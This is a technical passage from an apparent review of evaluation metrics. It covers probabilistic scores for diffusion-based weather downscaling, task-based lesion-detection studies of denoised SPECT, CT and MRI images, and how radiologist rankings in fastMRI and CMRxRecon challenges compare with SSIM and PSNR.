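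B-Gamma has the opposite weakness. It was accurate in each cell separately, but it draws rainfall in neighbouring cells independently, so heavy rain appears in scattered dots. When the researchers averaged each cell with its eight neighbours before calculating the statistics, B-Gamma underestimated average rainfall on wet days by about 10%, while both diffusion models remained realistic.

### Eight selected days

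To check the probabilities for individual days, Legasa and colleagues picked eight days from the test simulation and generated 1,000 maps of each day with each generative emulator. Five were unusual days, such as the wettest day over the whole map and a day of widespread drizzle. An earlier study had chosen the other three arbitrarily. After averaging over neighbouring cells, they checked whether the reference rainfall in each cell fell between the lowest and highest of the 1,000 simulated values, and they calculated the CRPS.

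Both diffusion models beat Asym on CRPS on all eight days, and neither was consistently better than the other. On one arbitrarily chosen day, CPMGEM's simulations all missed an area of rain in the south that ParamDiffusion's included. On the day with the most uneven rainfall, ParamDiffusion made part of the southeast too wet. On the drizzly day, Asym was already accurate, and the diffusion models gave a wider range of maps than the large-scale weather justified.

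The hardest day had the highest rainfall in a single cell, 268.5 mm, with only 27% of the map wet. Asym's largest error was 148.7 mm. In the worst cell, the reference rainfall was 54.9 mm above the highest of CPMGEM's 1,000 simulations and 50.6 mm above the highest of ParamDiffusion's. No emulator's range consistently included the most extreme rainfall. The study concludes that realistic long-run statistics are not enough to make diffusion models reliable for the most severe local storms.

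The test is harsher than it looks, because even a perfectly calibrated ensemble of 1,000 would leave the reference outside its range in about 1 cell in 500, or roughly eight cells of this map on an average day. The researchers also selected the record cell from about 140 million daily values because it was extreme, and misses are most likely at extremes. A shortfall of 50 mm is still large, but eight days are too few to tell how often such shortfalls occur.

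### A case in which the rankings agree

Molinaro, Siegenheim and colleagues (2026) found, in *Universal Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Downscaling*, that a diffusion model was at least as good as regression on both kinds of score. They trained one model to sharpen European weather maps from about 25 to 5 kilometres, applied it without retraining to forecasts from five systems, and compared the results with measurements from about 10,000 weather stations over a year.

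To separate the effect of the training method from that of the network, they also trained the same network as a regression model with an MSE penalty. The diffusion model had a lower RMSE than the regression model for wind speed at every forecast length, and a very similar RMSE for temperature. Its CRPS was much lower for both variables.

The RMSE was computed from the average of 16 maps, so the agreement does not contradict the theory. A perfect ensemble of 16 would have an RMSE about 3% higher than the posterior mean, because averaging 16 maps leaves some randomness. The diffusion model's lower RMSE for wind therefore means that the regression network was less accurate than the posterior mean. One possible reason is that both models learned from reconstructions of past weather, while the test used forecasts and station measurements. The lower RMSE is good evidence that the diffusion model's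 average is more accurate, but it doesn't show how a single map would score.

For short forecasts, the diffusion model often lowered CRPS by 15% to 30% compared with the original forecasts, while it usually improved RMSE by less than 10%. The CRPS improvement is harder to interpret because the original forecasts and the regression output were all single maps, so part of the gain would have come from any reasonable ensemble. The MSE-trained baseline is also the kind that Legasa and colleagues criticise, although their objection is strongest for rainfall and this study covered only temperature and wind.

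### Similar RMSE, different probabilities

The ranking can also reverse between two generative models. Liu, Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution-free climate downscaling with likelihood functional flow matching*, introduced CD-FFM, which generates daily temperature maps of Norway, Sweden and Finland with 1-kilometre cells. They compared it with the same network trained by regression and with a neural operator, a much larger generative network. These are the results for daily mean temperature in 2019:

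| Model | RMSE in °C (average map for ensembles) | CRPS in °C |
|---|---|---|
| Neural operator | **1.90** | 1.195 |
| CD-FFM | 1.97 | **1.008** |
| Regression | 1.98 | 1.422 |

The neural operator's average map was the most accurate, but its 16 maps were nearly identical. Their spread was 0.17 times the typical error, whereas a calibrated ensemble would have a ratio of 1. CD-FFM's ratio was 0.61, which is much better but still too low.

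Over three test years, CD-FFM's CRPS was 28% to 31% lower than the regression network's. In theory, adding a fixed error margin to the regression network's predictions could lower its CRPS by 29%. The study also tested the regression network with the most favourable bell-shaped margin, fitted on the test days themselves, and the observed temperatures were still about 1.5 times more probable on average under CD-FFM. CD-FFM's advantage was largest in valleys where cold air sometimes collects, so some of its information about uncertainty is specific to location.

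CRPS was almost no help in judging whether the maps looked like real temperature maps. Liu and colleagues trained five versions of CD-FFM that differed only in the random noise from which they generated each map. With independent noise in every cell, maps of flat terrain were about 30 times rougher than the observations. The CRPS of the five versions differed by no more than 0.08 °C for mean temperature and 0.008 °C for the daily maximum and minimum. For mean temperature, the smoothest version had the best CRPS, although its maps of flat terrain had only about half the observed roughness. The researchers chose the final version by its spectrum and roughness instead.

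A model can reproduce the overall distribution of extremes well and still miss individual events or generate unrealistic temperatures. Over the whole year, CD-FFM's 99th percentile of daily maximum temperature was only 0.16 °C too low. But when Helsinki reached 33.0 °C in July 2019, only 0.5% of the samples were that hot, and the median sample was 30.2 °C, slightly below the regression forecast of 30.5 °C. CD-FFM also generated some temperatures below −40 °C, which never occurred in the reference data.

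### Extreme rain against a physics-based model

Most studies compare neural networks with each other, but Lima, Koukoula and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, compared a diffusion model with WRF, a simulator that solves the physical equations of the atmosphere. They increased the resolution of forecasts made one, two and three weeks before two violent Swiss storms, in June 2018 and June 2021. The reference data combined radar and rain gauge measurements on a 1-kilometre grid.

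The table shows skill scores for forecasts three weeks ahead. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always forecasting the average summer rainfall, and a negative score is worse than that. The distribution score compares how often different rainfall amounts occur overall, and the spectrum score compares the variation at each scale.

| Storm and forecast | CRPS | Distribution | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
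| 2018, coarse ensemble | 0.18 | 0.31 | −0.12 |
| 2018, diffusion model | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 2018, WRF | **0.32** | **0.79** | **0.23** |
| 2021, coarse ensemble | **0.17** | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| 2021, diffusion model | **0.17** | **0.31** | **0.01** |
| 2021, WRF | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.34 |

The diffusion model improved the distribution and spectrum of the coarse ensemble but left its CRPS unchanged. At one and two weeks, their CRPS values also differed by at most 0.02. Judged by CRPS alone, sharpening the forecasts would seem to have achieved nothing. The diffusion model also had a better fraction skill score, calculated with windows of 15 by 15 kilometres, than the coarse forecasts at every rainfall threshold shown.

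WRF generally did best on the 2018 storm, in which groups of thunderstorms kept setting off new ones. Lima and colleagues think WRF's very short time steps helped, because the coarse forecasts supply rainfall only every six hours. The diffusion model did better on most measures for the more coherent storm that crossed the country in 2021.

WRF's results are uncertain because each run took about 24 hours, so the researchers could run only three, compared with 50 diffusion samples. To compensate, they used the fair version of CRPS, which assumes that ensemble members are drawn at random. But they deliberately chose three very different coarse forecasts to drive WRF, those with the lowest, middle and highest rainfall. Spreading out the members this way can make the score too favorable. In the earlier example, the ensemble {0, 20} has a fair CRPS of zero whether the outcome is 0 or 20. Some of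 WRF's lead in 2018 may therefore come from how the researchers chose its members.

The study shows that the ranking of the methods can change from one storm to the next, even with the same region, models and scores. It covers only two storms, so it can't establish which method is better for extreme rain in general.

### Cyclones and climate projections

Realistic spectra and good probability scores don't guarantee realistic extremes either. After the usual training, Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues' diffusion model produced realistic small-scale patterns and good CRPS values. But for Hurricane Idalia in 2023, it did not produce the lowest pressures and highest winds found in the high-resolution forecasts. The researchers think the model was trained with too little noise to learn how to build a cyclone from nothing. Further training with much stronger noise brought the range of pressures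 and winds close to the target, although the peak winds were still slightly too weak.

Long-term climate projections may have no reference map for a given day. A global climate model simulates plausible weather, not the weather that occurred, so its map for 1 June 2005 has no reason to match that day's observations. Pixel-based metrics and CRPS would mostly measure this mismatch. *GCD* (2026), which sharpens the output of five climate models, therefore compares statistics such as the 99th percentile with those of past weather and does not claim that any individual event is correct. This comparison can show whether the model produces strong winds about as often as the real atmosphere, but not whether it gives the right probabilities for a particular day.

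## Does a better pixel score mean that a lesion is easier to detect?

Often it does not. In several studies of medical scans, denoising with a neural network greatly improved PSNR or SSIM but made lesions no easier to find, and sometimes harder. The result depends on the size of the lesion and on who or what is looking for it. In some tests, detection and pixel scores improved together.

### How researchers measure detection

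Task-based assessment rates images by how well an observer can do a particular task with them. For lesion detection, the researcher chooses a signal (the lesion), a set of varied backgrounds (such as hearts of many shapes) and an observer. The observer views images with and without the lesion and gives higher scores to those that seem more likely to contain it. The observer can be a person or a model observer, which is a formula or a neural network.

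For example, an observer might score three images that contain a lesion at 9, 7 and 4, and three healthy images at 6, 3 and 2. If it reports a lesion whenever the score is above 5, it finds two of the three lesions and raises one false alarm. With a threshold of 3.5, it finds all three and still raises one false alarm. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of lesions found against the share of healthy images wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold.

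The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen image with a lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Here that happens in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. The AUC is 0.5 for an observer who guesses and 1 for a perfect observer.

AUC depends on how far apart the two groups of scores are compared with the spread within each group. The detectability index *d′* is the difference between the two average scores divided by their standard deviation. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, then:

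$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(d'/\sqrt{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A *d′* of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, and a *d′* of 3 gives 0.98.

### The ideal observer

The ideal observer scores an image *g* by how much more probable it is with a lesion than without one:

$$\Lambda(g) = \frac{p(g\,|\,\text{lesion})}{p(g\,|\,\text{no lesion})}$$

The ideal observer has the highest AUC that any observer can reach on the same images, and processing the images cannot raise it. If another observer could do better with a denoised image, the ideal observer could run the same denoising program on the original and copy that observer's answer. Liu and colleagues' theorem about classifiers for raw measurements uses the same principle.

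People are not ideal observers, so processing can help them. Suppose that a lesion is 1 unit brighter than a flat background, and that every pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A weak observer looks only at the pixel in the centre of the lesion. A simple denoiser then replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. These are the AUCs:

| Lesion size | Weak observer, noisy image | Weak observer, denoised image | Ideal observer, noisy image |
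|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 pixels | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 pixel | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

In a 64-by-64 image, the denoiser raises PSNR by about 9.5 dB for either lesion. For the larger lesion, it does the averaging that the ideal observer would have done anyway. For the smaller one, it reduces the noise to a third of its original level but the contrast to a ninth.

Researchers can rarely calculate the ideal observer's score exactly, so they often approximate it by training a neural network to tell images with a lesion from images without one. A simpler model, the Hotelling observer, computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights based on the lesion's average appearance and how the noise varies from pixel to pixel. The channelized Hotelling observer first reduces the image to a few numbers, each measuring the strength of one band of coarse or fine patterns, much as human vision does.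 Studies have found that it performs similarly to people at detecting heart defects in known places.

### Denoising studies from 2021 to 2023

*Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used simulated nuclear medicine images with random soft lumps in the background. Half of the images had a small, faint spot in the centre. The researchers trained denoising networks with 3 to 13 layers. The noisy images had an RMSE of 75.4 and an SSIM of 0.37. Denoising with three layers changed these to 13.1 and 0.94, and denoising with 13 layers changed them to 11.5 and 0.95.

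The approximate ideal observer and the Hotelling observer both did worse on the denoised images than on the noisy ones, and their performance fell further as the networks got deeper. The same happened with networks trained to match image-recognition features instead of pixels, so training on squared error was not the only cause. In a related test with linear networks, the Hotelling observer's AUC was 0.638 on the noisy images, 0.628 after nine layers and 0.616 after 15. The drop is small but several times the standard error of 0.003.

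There were two exceptions, both consistent with the example above. Denoising caused no significant loss for the largest lesions, and a shallow denoising network improved a weak neural observer's performance.

Two later studies tested SPECT, a scan in which a camera counts photons from a radioactive tracer in the patient's body. Heart muscle with poor blood flow takes up less tracer and appears as a dimmer patch, called a perfusion defect. As in CT, a lower dose is safer but gives a noisier image.

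*Investigating the limited performance of a deep-learning-based SPECT denoising approach* (Yu, Rahman and Jha, 2022) used simple simulated objects and a fifth of the normal photon count. It tested 20 types of circular lesion, with five sizes from 10 to 30 mm and four levels of contrast. Denoising lowered RMSE from 0.0562 to 0.0302, equivalent to a 5.4 dB gain in PSNR, and raised SSIM from 0.40 to 0.77. But the overall AUC of a channelized Hotelling observer fell from 0.805 to 0.665, and denoising did not improve detection for any of the 20 types. At the highest contrast, the AUC fell less for larger lesions.

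The second study was more realistic. In *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*, Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023) created 4,800 virtual patients with varied bodies, hearts and tracer uptake, and simulated the photons reaching a clinical scanner. They tested four types of defect at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the normal dose, and trained a separate network for each of the 16 combinations.

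RMSE and SSIM improved in all 16 cases, but the AUC did not change significantly in any of them. The network removed a real defect that was visible before denoising in some images and added a false one in others. These results are weaker evidence of harm than those of the 2022 study, but they show that large gains in pixel scores may not help detection at all. Each network learned from only 200 pairs of images, so a larger training set might have given better results.

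### Why the lesion fades with the noise

Yu and colleagues traced the result to two opposing effects. The channelized Hotelling observer's detectability can be written as a sum over independent patterns in its measurements:

$$d'^2 = \sum_m \frac{\alpha_m^2}{\lambda_m}$$

Here $\alpha_m$ is the average difference that the defect makes to pattern *m*, and $\lambda_m$ is the variance of that pattern from one image to another. Denoising reduced the variances, which helps detection, but it also reduced the differences enough that *d′* fell overall.

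For example, if a network halves both the lesion's contrast and the standard deviation of the noise, the lesion is as detectable as before. But PSNR rises by almost 6 dB if noise causes nearly all of the error, because a small lesion barely affects an average over the whole image, as the calculation for erased brain infarcts showed.

The 2022 SPECT study suggests that the network acts like a low-pass filter, which keeps broad patterns and suppresses fine ones. This would explain why detection worsened more for smaller lesions.

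In the 2021 study, Li and colleagues found that denoising also changed the noise statistics. Denoised images varied mainly in a few patterns and hardly at all in the rest, especially after a deep network. The Hotelling observer, which uses these variations to separate the lesion from the background, lost accuracy. An observer that used only the lesion's average appearance was much less affected. The linear networks kept almost all the information until the last layer, which merges 32 filtered versions of the image into one.

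### Training a network to preserve the lesion

If the problem is that the network discards features that the observer needs, then training it to keep them should help. Rahman, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DEMIST*, added a second penalty to the usual MSE training. It measures how much the denoised image differs from the normal-dose image in the channelized Hotelling observer's measurements around the defect. They used heart scans from 338 real patients with no defects, simulated lower doses and inserted artificial defects. They also trained the same network with the MSE penalty alone:

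| Images | RMSE, 6.25% dose | SSIM, 6.25% dose | RMSE, 12.5% dose | SSIM, 12.5% dose | RMSE, 25% dose | SSIM, 25% dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not denoised | 6.87 | 0.77 | 4.81 | 0.86 | 3.16 | 0.93 |
| Denoised, MSE penalty alone | **5.00** | **0.85** | 4.10 | 0.89 | 2.94 | 0.93 |
| Denoised with DEMIST | 5.58 | 0.84 | **4.01** | 0.89 | 2.94 | **0.94** |

DEMIST had a significantly higher AUC than both the MSE-trained network and the undenoised images at every dose. At the lowest dose, the MSE-trained network had the better RMSE (by about 1 dB of PSNR) and the better SSIM, so the pixel scores ranked the two networks in the opposite order from AUC. At the other two doses, the two networks had nearly the same pixel scores despite the difference in detection.

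The test favoured DEMIST because the method's training penalty used the same kind of measurements as the model observer that evaluated it. The researchers also used that observer to choose the penalty's weight. A second model observer gave similar results, but it also used channel measurements.

*SPASHT* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to heart scans with fewer camera angles and included human readers. Again, the MSE-trained and task-trained networks had very similar pixel scores. With a third of the usual angles, the MSE-trained network had an RMSE of 21.48 and an SSIM of 0.48, and the task-trained network had an RMSE of 20.18 and an SSIM of 0.50. With a sixth of the angles, the MSE-trained network scored slightly better on both. In example images, the MSE-trained network tended to wash out the defect.

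Four trained readers, none of them physicians, then rated 60 scans, half of which had a defect. Each scan appeared in three versions:

| Reader | AUC, a third of the angles | AUC, same data after SPASHT | AUC, all angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

All four readers improved with SPASHT, which closed a little over half of the average gap between the short and full scans. This is direct evidence that a network can help people find defects. But the readers did not see the MSE-trained network's images, so the study can't show whether they would have ranked the two networks differently from RMSE and SSIM.

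*Task-based Regularization in Penalized Least-Squares for Binary Signal Detection Tasks* (2025) reports a similar result from denoising tests on synthetic textures. A standard denoising network produced clean images but lost information about the signal. Putting more weight on a task-based penalty in a different denoising method raised the AUC.

### Accelerated MRI

Denoising starts from a complete but noisy image, whereas an accelerated MRI scan may never record some of the information. The ideal observer can show how much is missing. If it can't detect a lesion in the raw k-space data, no reconstruction can make the lesion reliably detectable.

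Li, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods*, simulated a scanner with eight receiver coils and placed small, bright lesions at random points in the brain's white matter. They generated the brains with a diffusion model and trained a neural network to approximate the ideal observer on the raw data. They also tested two reconstruction methods. The first applies the inverse Fourier transform to each coil's data and combines the results. The second is a U-Net, a common type of regression network.

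| Acceleration | RMSE, plain | RMSE, U-Net | SSIM, plain | SSIM, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.097 | 0.016 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 4 times | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 8 times | 0.130 | 0.026 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| 12 times | 0.155 | 0.032 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

At fourfold acceleration, the U-Net's advantage in RMSE corresponds to more than 13 dB of PSNR. But the U-Net did not improve detection at any acceleration, and in the example images the lesion disappeared at fourfold acceleration and above. The ideal observer's performance on the raw data also fell as the scan got faster, so some of the information was lost before reconstruction.

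The plain method's RMSE was already 0.097 with complete data, so most of the U-Net's lead at fourfold acceleration can't come from filling in the skipped parts of k-space. The U-Net was mainly correcting errors that the plain method makes even on a full scan.

*Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up at the US Food and Drug Administration, gives a more mixed picture. To test whether a reconstruction preserves fine detail, the researchers inserted either a short line or two neighbouring dots into simulated brain scans and asked observers to tell them apart. They trained a neural observer using only signals that a human reader had identified perfectly, then compared it with four other trained readers who were not physicians.

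The readers saw pairs of images, one of each kind, and chose the one with two dots. The share of correct answers in such a test is equivalent to the AUC. These are the results for signals 5 to 8 mm long:

| Acceleration | Method | PSNR in dB | Human readers | Neural observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 times | Plain | 28.4 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| | U-Net | 33.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 16.4 times | Plain | 26.6 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
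| | U-Net | 33.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The signals were brighter at the higher acceleration, so the two halves of the table aren't comparable. Yu and colleagues conclude that PSNR and detection disagreed at 16.4 times acceleration, because the neural observer did about as well with the plain images as with the U-Net's, or slightly better, at most signal lengths. But the human readers did better with the U-Net at both accelerations, which agrees with PSNR. The neural observer passed the study's test of similarity to people, but the test allowed a difference of up to 0.1, which is more than the 0.07 that the readers gained from the U-Net at 16.4 times. The result fits the theory that processing helps weaker observers most.

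PSNR was still a poor guide to how safe the faster scan was. The U-Net's PSNR was almost the same at 4.9 and 16.4 times acceleration, but its AUC, measured by the neural observer, was lower at 16.4 times. For 4 mm signals, the AUC was about 25% lower than that of a complete scan at 4.9 times and about 40% lower at 16.4 times. For 5 mm signals, it was about 5% lower and 10% lower. In one example at 16.4 times, the U-Net turned a line into something resembling two dots, although its image had a higher PSNR and SSIM than the plain one.

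### A CT study with a smaller effect

The most recent study, Sereda and Jha (2026), in *One Step Is Optimal*, used real low-dose CT scans of the abdomen. The researchers added blurred spots at three levels of contrast, measured in Hounsfield units (HU), the brightness scale of CT. Networks trained on full-dose scans gained about 4 dB of PSNR and raised SSIM from 0.88 to about 0.93. The table gives the average *d′* of a channelized Hotelling observer, with approximate AUCs from the formula for bell curves:

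| Lesion contrast | *d′*, low-dose scan | *d′*, denoised | AUC, low-dose scan | AUC, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 HU | 1.51 | 1.55 | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| 80 HU | 3.03 | 3.08 | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| 160 HU | 6.06 | 5.66 | Above 0.9999 | Above 0.9999 |

At 160 HU, *d′* fell in all 27 runs, which covered three networks, three training methods and three random seeds. Sereda and Jha present this as a loss of detectability despite better pixel scores, but these lesions are almost impossible to miss with or without denoising. Detection barely changed for the faint lesions, where an improvement would matter. Even the full-dose scans had a *d′* only about 2% higher than the low-dose ones, so there was very little for denoising to recover. The study therefore shows that a 4 dB gain can make almost no difference to a task, but it is weak evidence that denoising makes lesions harder to find.

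### Known places, artificial lesions and regression networks

In most of these studies, the observer knew where the lesion would be. Doctors usually have to search for it, which is much harder. If *d′* is 3 at each possible location, an observer who knows where to look has an AUC of 0.98, but one who must choose the most suspicious of 100 locations picks the right one about two-thirds of the time. Denoising might make this search easier by removing noise that looks like a lesion, or harder by creating false lesions. A test at a single known location can't measure either effect. The 2025 MRI study used random locations, and *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction Methods for Photoacoustic Computed Tomography* (2026) includes a task in which the observer must also pick the lesion's location from several candidates.

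The lesions were also artificial, even in the studies that used real scans. With artificial lesions, researchers know the right answer for every image, but real lesions have irregular shapes and may change the surrounding tissue. Model observers did most of the detecting, and the human readers were not physicians, so these studies can't replace readings by radiologists.

Almost all the networks were regression models, and none of the studies measured how well observers detect real lesions in a generative model's images. Sereda and Jha tested a type of generative model for false lesions and found no clear increase, but they tested only lesion-free areas. The results show that PSNR and SSIM can be poor guides to detection, but they don't show that a generative model would do better.

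In theory, a lesion could be harder to detect in a generative model's sample from the posterior than in the posterior mean. Suppose that half of all measurements imply an 80% chance of a lesion and the other half a 20% chance. The posterior mean shows the lesion at 80% or 20% of its full contrast, and an observer who can see the difference has an AUC of 0.80. A posterior sample shows either a complete lesion or none. It shows a lesion in 68% of patients who have one and 32% of those who don't, so the AUC is only 0.68. An observer would need many samples from the same measurement to recover the lost information. However, a reader who can't see a lesion at 20% or even 80% contrast can't detect it in the posterior mean, and might do better with the sample.

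## Do radiologists and segmentation models rank reconstructions as PSNR and SSIM do?

Radiologists usually prefer the reconstruction with the highest SSIM when its score is clearly ahead. When the scores are close, radiologists often rank the reconstructions differently from SSIM, but they also tend to disagree with each other. Segmentation networks, which outline tissues in a scan, can perform almost equally well on reconstructions with very different pixel scores. Much of the evidence about radiologists comes from public competitions, where the organizers used SSIM to choose which entrants' images the radiologists saw.

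### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

New York University and Facebook AI Research ran the fastMRI challenges to compare methods for shortening MRI scans. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2021) describes the second challenge, which used brain scans. Eight groups submitted reconstructions from incomplete k-space data. Two tracks, at fourfold and eightfold acceleration, used data from Siemens scanners, which had also produced the training data. A "Transfer" track, at fourfold acceleration, used data from GE and Philips scanners, which were not represented in the training data.

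The organisers sent the three submissions with the highest average SSIM in each track to six radiologists. For each track, a neuroradiologist had chosen six scans, most of them showing abnormalities such as tumours and strokes. The radiologists ranked the three versions of each scan by how well they showed the abnormality, using the reference image as a guide. They did not know which team had produced which image.

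| Track | Team | SSIM | Average rank from radiologists (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | AIRS Medical | **0.964** | **1.36** |
| | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 |
| | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 |
| 8 times | AIRS Medical | **0.952** | **1.28** |
| | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 |
| | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 |
| Transfer | AIRS Medical | **0.940** | **1.11** |
| | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 |
| | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 |

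AIRS Medical came first on both criteria in every track. In 16 of the 18 scans, the radiologists gave their best ranking to the image with the highest SSIM, whereas picking at random would match them in about six. Muckley and colleagues found a similar relation for PSNR. These results do support pixel scores, but the 18 scans are not independent tests, because AIRS Medical was the strongest team throughout. Any score that ranked it first would have done about as well.

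The radiologists ranked Neurospin above ATB at both fourfold and eightfold acceleration, while SSIM ranked ATB higher at both. At eightfold acceleration, the teams' average ranks differ by only 0.03. Each average comes from 36 rankings (six radiologists and six scans), so the teams would have tied if one radiologist had moved one image by one place. The gap in average rank is larger at fourfold acceleration, but the SSIM scores there differ by only 0.001. If the radiologists had no preference between the two teams, their rankings would still reverse the SSIM order at both accelerations about one time in four.

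### What the radiologists did not see

The challenge chose its finalists by SSIM, so its results cannot show whether radiologists would have preferred a submission with a low SSIM. One team, HungryGrads, set the empty background of its images to almost zero. The reference images have noise there, and the mismatch lowered the team's SSIM by about 0.3, although the background has no clinical importance. When Muckley and colleagues masked the background, the team's scores rose markedly, but not enough to reach the final. Masking would have put another team, ATB, among the Transfer finalists. In the previous year's challenge, one team had trained a network to add the background noise back.

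All five finalist teams also used SSIM, or a version of it that compares images at several sizes, as all or part of the training loss. Because the radiologists chose among models tuned for the same score, their ranking is weak evidence of how they would judge a generative model. Some participants thought that tuning for SSIM encouraged smoother images than radiologists would want.

A highly ranked image may still be unsafe to use. At eightfold acceleration and in the Transfer track, several radiologists said that none of the images would be acceptable. Two images with high SSIM scores also contained false details. Neurospin's network, XPDNet, drew a false blood vessel in one fourfold scan, possibly because of metal surgical staples nearby. ATB's network added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled gap.

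### Kendall's W and disagreement between radiologists

Muckley and colleagues measured how far the radiologists agreed with each other using Kendall's *W*. Suppose *m* radiologists each rank *n* images. Add up the ranks that image *j* receives to get $R_j$, and let $\bar R$ be the average of these sums. Then:

$$W = \frac{12\sum_j (R_j-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

*W* is 1 if all the radiologists rank the images in the same order and 0 if every image has the same rank total. For example, if all six radiologists put image A first but split evenly on whether B or C comes second, the rank totals are 6, 15 and 15, and *W* is 0.75. Six people ranking at random would produce an average *W* of about 0.17.

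The average *W* was 0.457 in the fourfold track, 0.386 in the eightfold track and 0.781 in the Transfer track. The average Spearman correlation between two radiologists' rankings is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, or roughly 0.35, 0.26 and 0.74 for the three tracks. In the first two tracks, a metric that matched a given radiologist as well as another radiologist did would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.3. A weak correlation with one radiologist is not enough to show that a metric ranks images poorly.

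Muckley and colleagues conclude that agreement generally rose as the gaps between SSIM scores widened. The SSIM gap between second and third place was 0.001 at fourfold acceleration, 0.002 at eightfold and 0.017 in the Transfer track, where agreement (*W*) was highest. But agreement was lower at eightfold than at fourfold acceleration, even though every SSIM gap was wider. The evidence for their conclusion comes mostly from the Transfer track, in which ResoNNance's images had obvious artefacts on the GE scans.

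The first fastMRI challenge, held in 2019 on knee scans, supports the same conclusion. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell et al., 2020) reports that seven radiologists ranked the four finalists in each track by overall image quality. In the fourfold track, the finalists' SSIM scores ranged only from 0.927 to 0.928. Three radiologists ranked one of the two lowest-rated submissions first, and the other four ranked it last. Calculated from the published average ranks, *W* is about 0.04, lower than the 0.14 expected if seven people ranked at random. Knoll and colleagues argue that SSIM was right, because the images were probably equally good and the radiologists' rankings reflected personal taste.

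In the eightfold track, where *W* is about 0.43, the radiologists' clear favourite also scored best on SSIM and PSNR. These cases suggest that when a difference in SSIM is tiny, a single panel's ranking is close to random. Disagreement between such a panel and SSIM is weak evidence of a rank reversal.

### A reversal that noise does not easily explain

The 2019 challenge also had a track in which the organisers merged the data from the scanner's several receiver coils into one channel. This leaves less information for the model to work with, and scores were much lower. Here the radiologists had a strong preference, and PSNR contradicted it:

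| Team | PSNR in dB | SSIM | Sharpness (1 is best, 4 is worst) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almsterdam | 32.55 | **0.754** | **2.29** | **1.29** |
| JG | 32.48 | 0.750 | 2.71 | 2.57 |
| Philips & LUMC | 32.67 | 0.751 | 3.00 | 2.71 |
| Samoyed | **32.76** | 0.751 | 3.29 | 3.43 |

Five of the seven radiologists ranked Almsterdam first and the other two ranked it second, although its PSNR was only the third highest. Samoyed had the highest PSNR but the worst average rank and the worst rating for sharpness, as expected if a model lowers its squared error by blurring. Almsterdam also had the highest SSIM, but SSIM ranked the other three models differently from the radiologists.

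Nearly all the radiologists chose the same winner, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the PSNR difference is small, with Samoyed's MSE about 5% lower than Almsterdam's. The scores also cover the whole test set, while each radiologist saw five randomly chosen patients per track. The result shows that radiologists can prefer the model with the lower PSNR when the gap is 0.2 dB, but not that they would when it is 2 dB.

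The radiologists in 2019 judged general quality, not whether they could make a diagnosis. In one scan, a small bony outgrowth was visible in the reference but in none of the four reconstructions at fourfold acceleration. A ranking can't show that the outgrowth is missing from all four, because it only compares them with each other. Knoll and colleagues recommended that radiologists judge images by diagnostic interpretation, and in 2020 the organisers asked instead how well each image showed the abnormality.

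### Heart scans that radiologists rated above the reference

In CMRxRecon2024, a later competition on heart MRI, the radiologists gave each image a score instead of ranking the teams. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Learning-based Model for Cardiac Image Reconstruction*, describe two tasks. In Task 1, models had to reconstruct some types of heart scan that were missing from their training data. In Task 2, a single model had to handle several ways of skipping k-space data, at accelerations from 4 to 24. Three radiologists rated the five teams with the highest SSIM on ten random cases per task, from 1 (non-diagnostic) to 5 (excellent). They also rated the reference images. These are the results for Task 2:

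| Team | SSIM | PSNR in dB | Radiologists' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, CBIM | **0.977** | **43.33** | **4.86** |
| S2, direct | 0.974 | 42.58 | 4.83 |
| S3, imr | 0.970 | 41.69 | **4.86** |
| S4, CardiAxs | 0.954 | 39.47 | 4.74 |
| S5, ITU PIMI Lab | 0.947 | 38.76 | 4.72 |
| Reference image | – | – | 4.47 |

S3 was third on SSIM and PSNR, but it tied with S1 and beat S2 on the radiologists' scores. Its lead over S2 was 0.03 points, about what one extra point on one of 30 ratings would add, so the conflict Wang and colleagues present between the metrics and the radiologists is slight. Across the five teams, the Spearman correlation between SSIM and the radiologists' scores, calculated from the table, is 0.82. In Task 1, it is 0.92. Each correlation covers only five teams, and four of the five in each task scored within 0.15 points of the winner, so the rating scale barely separated them.

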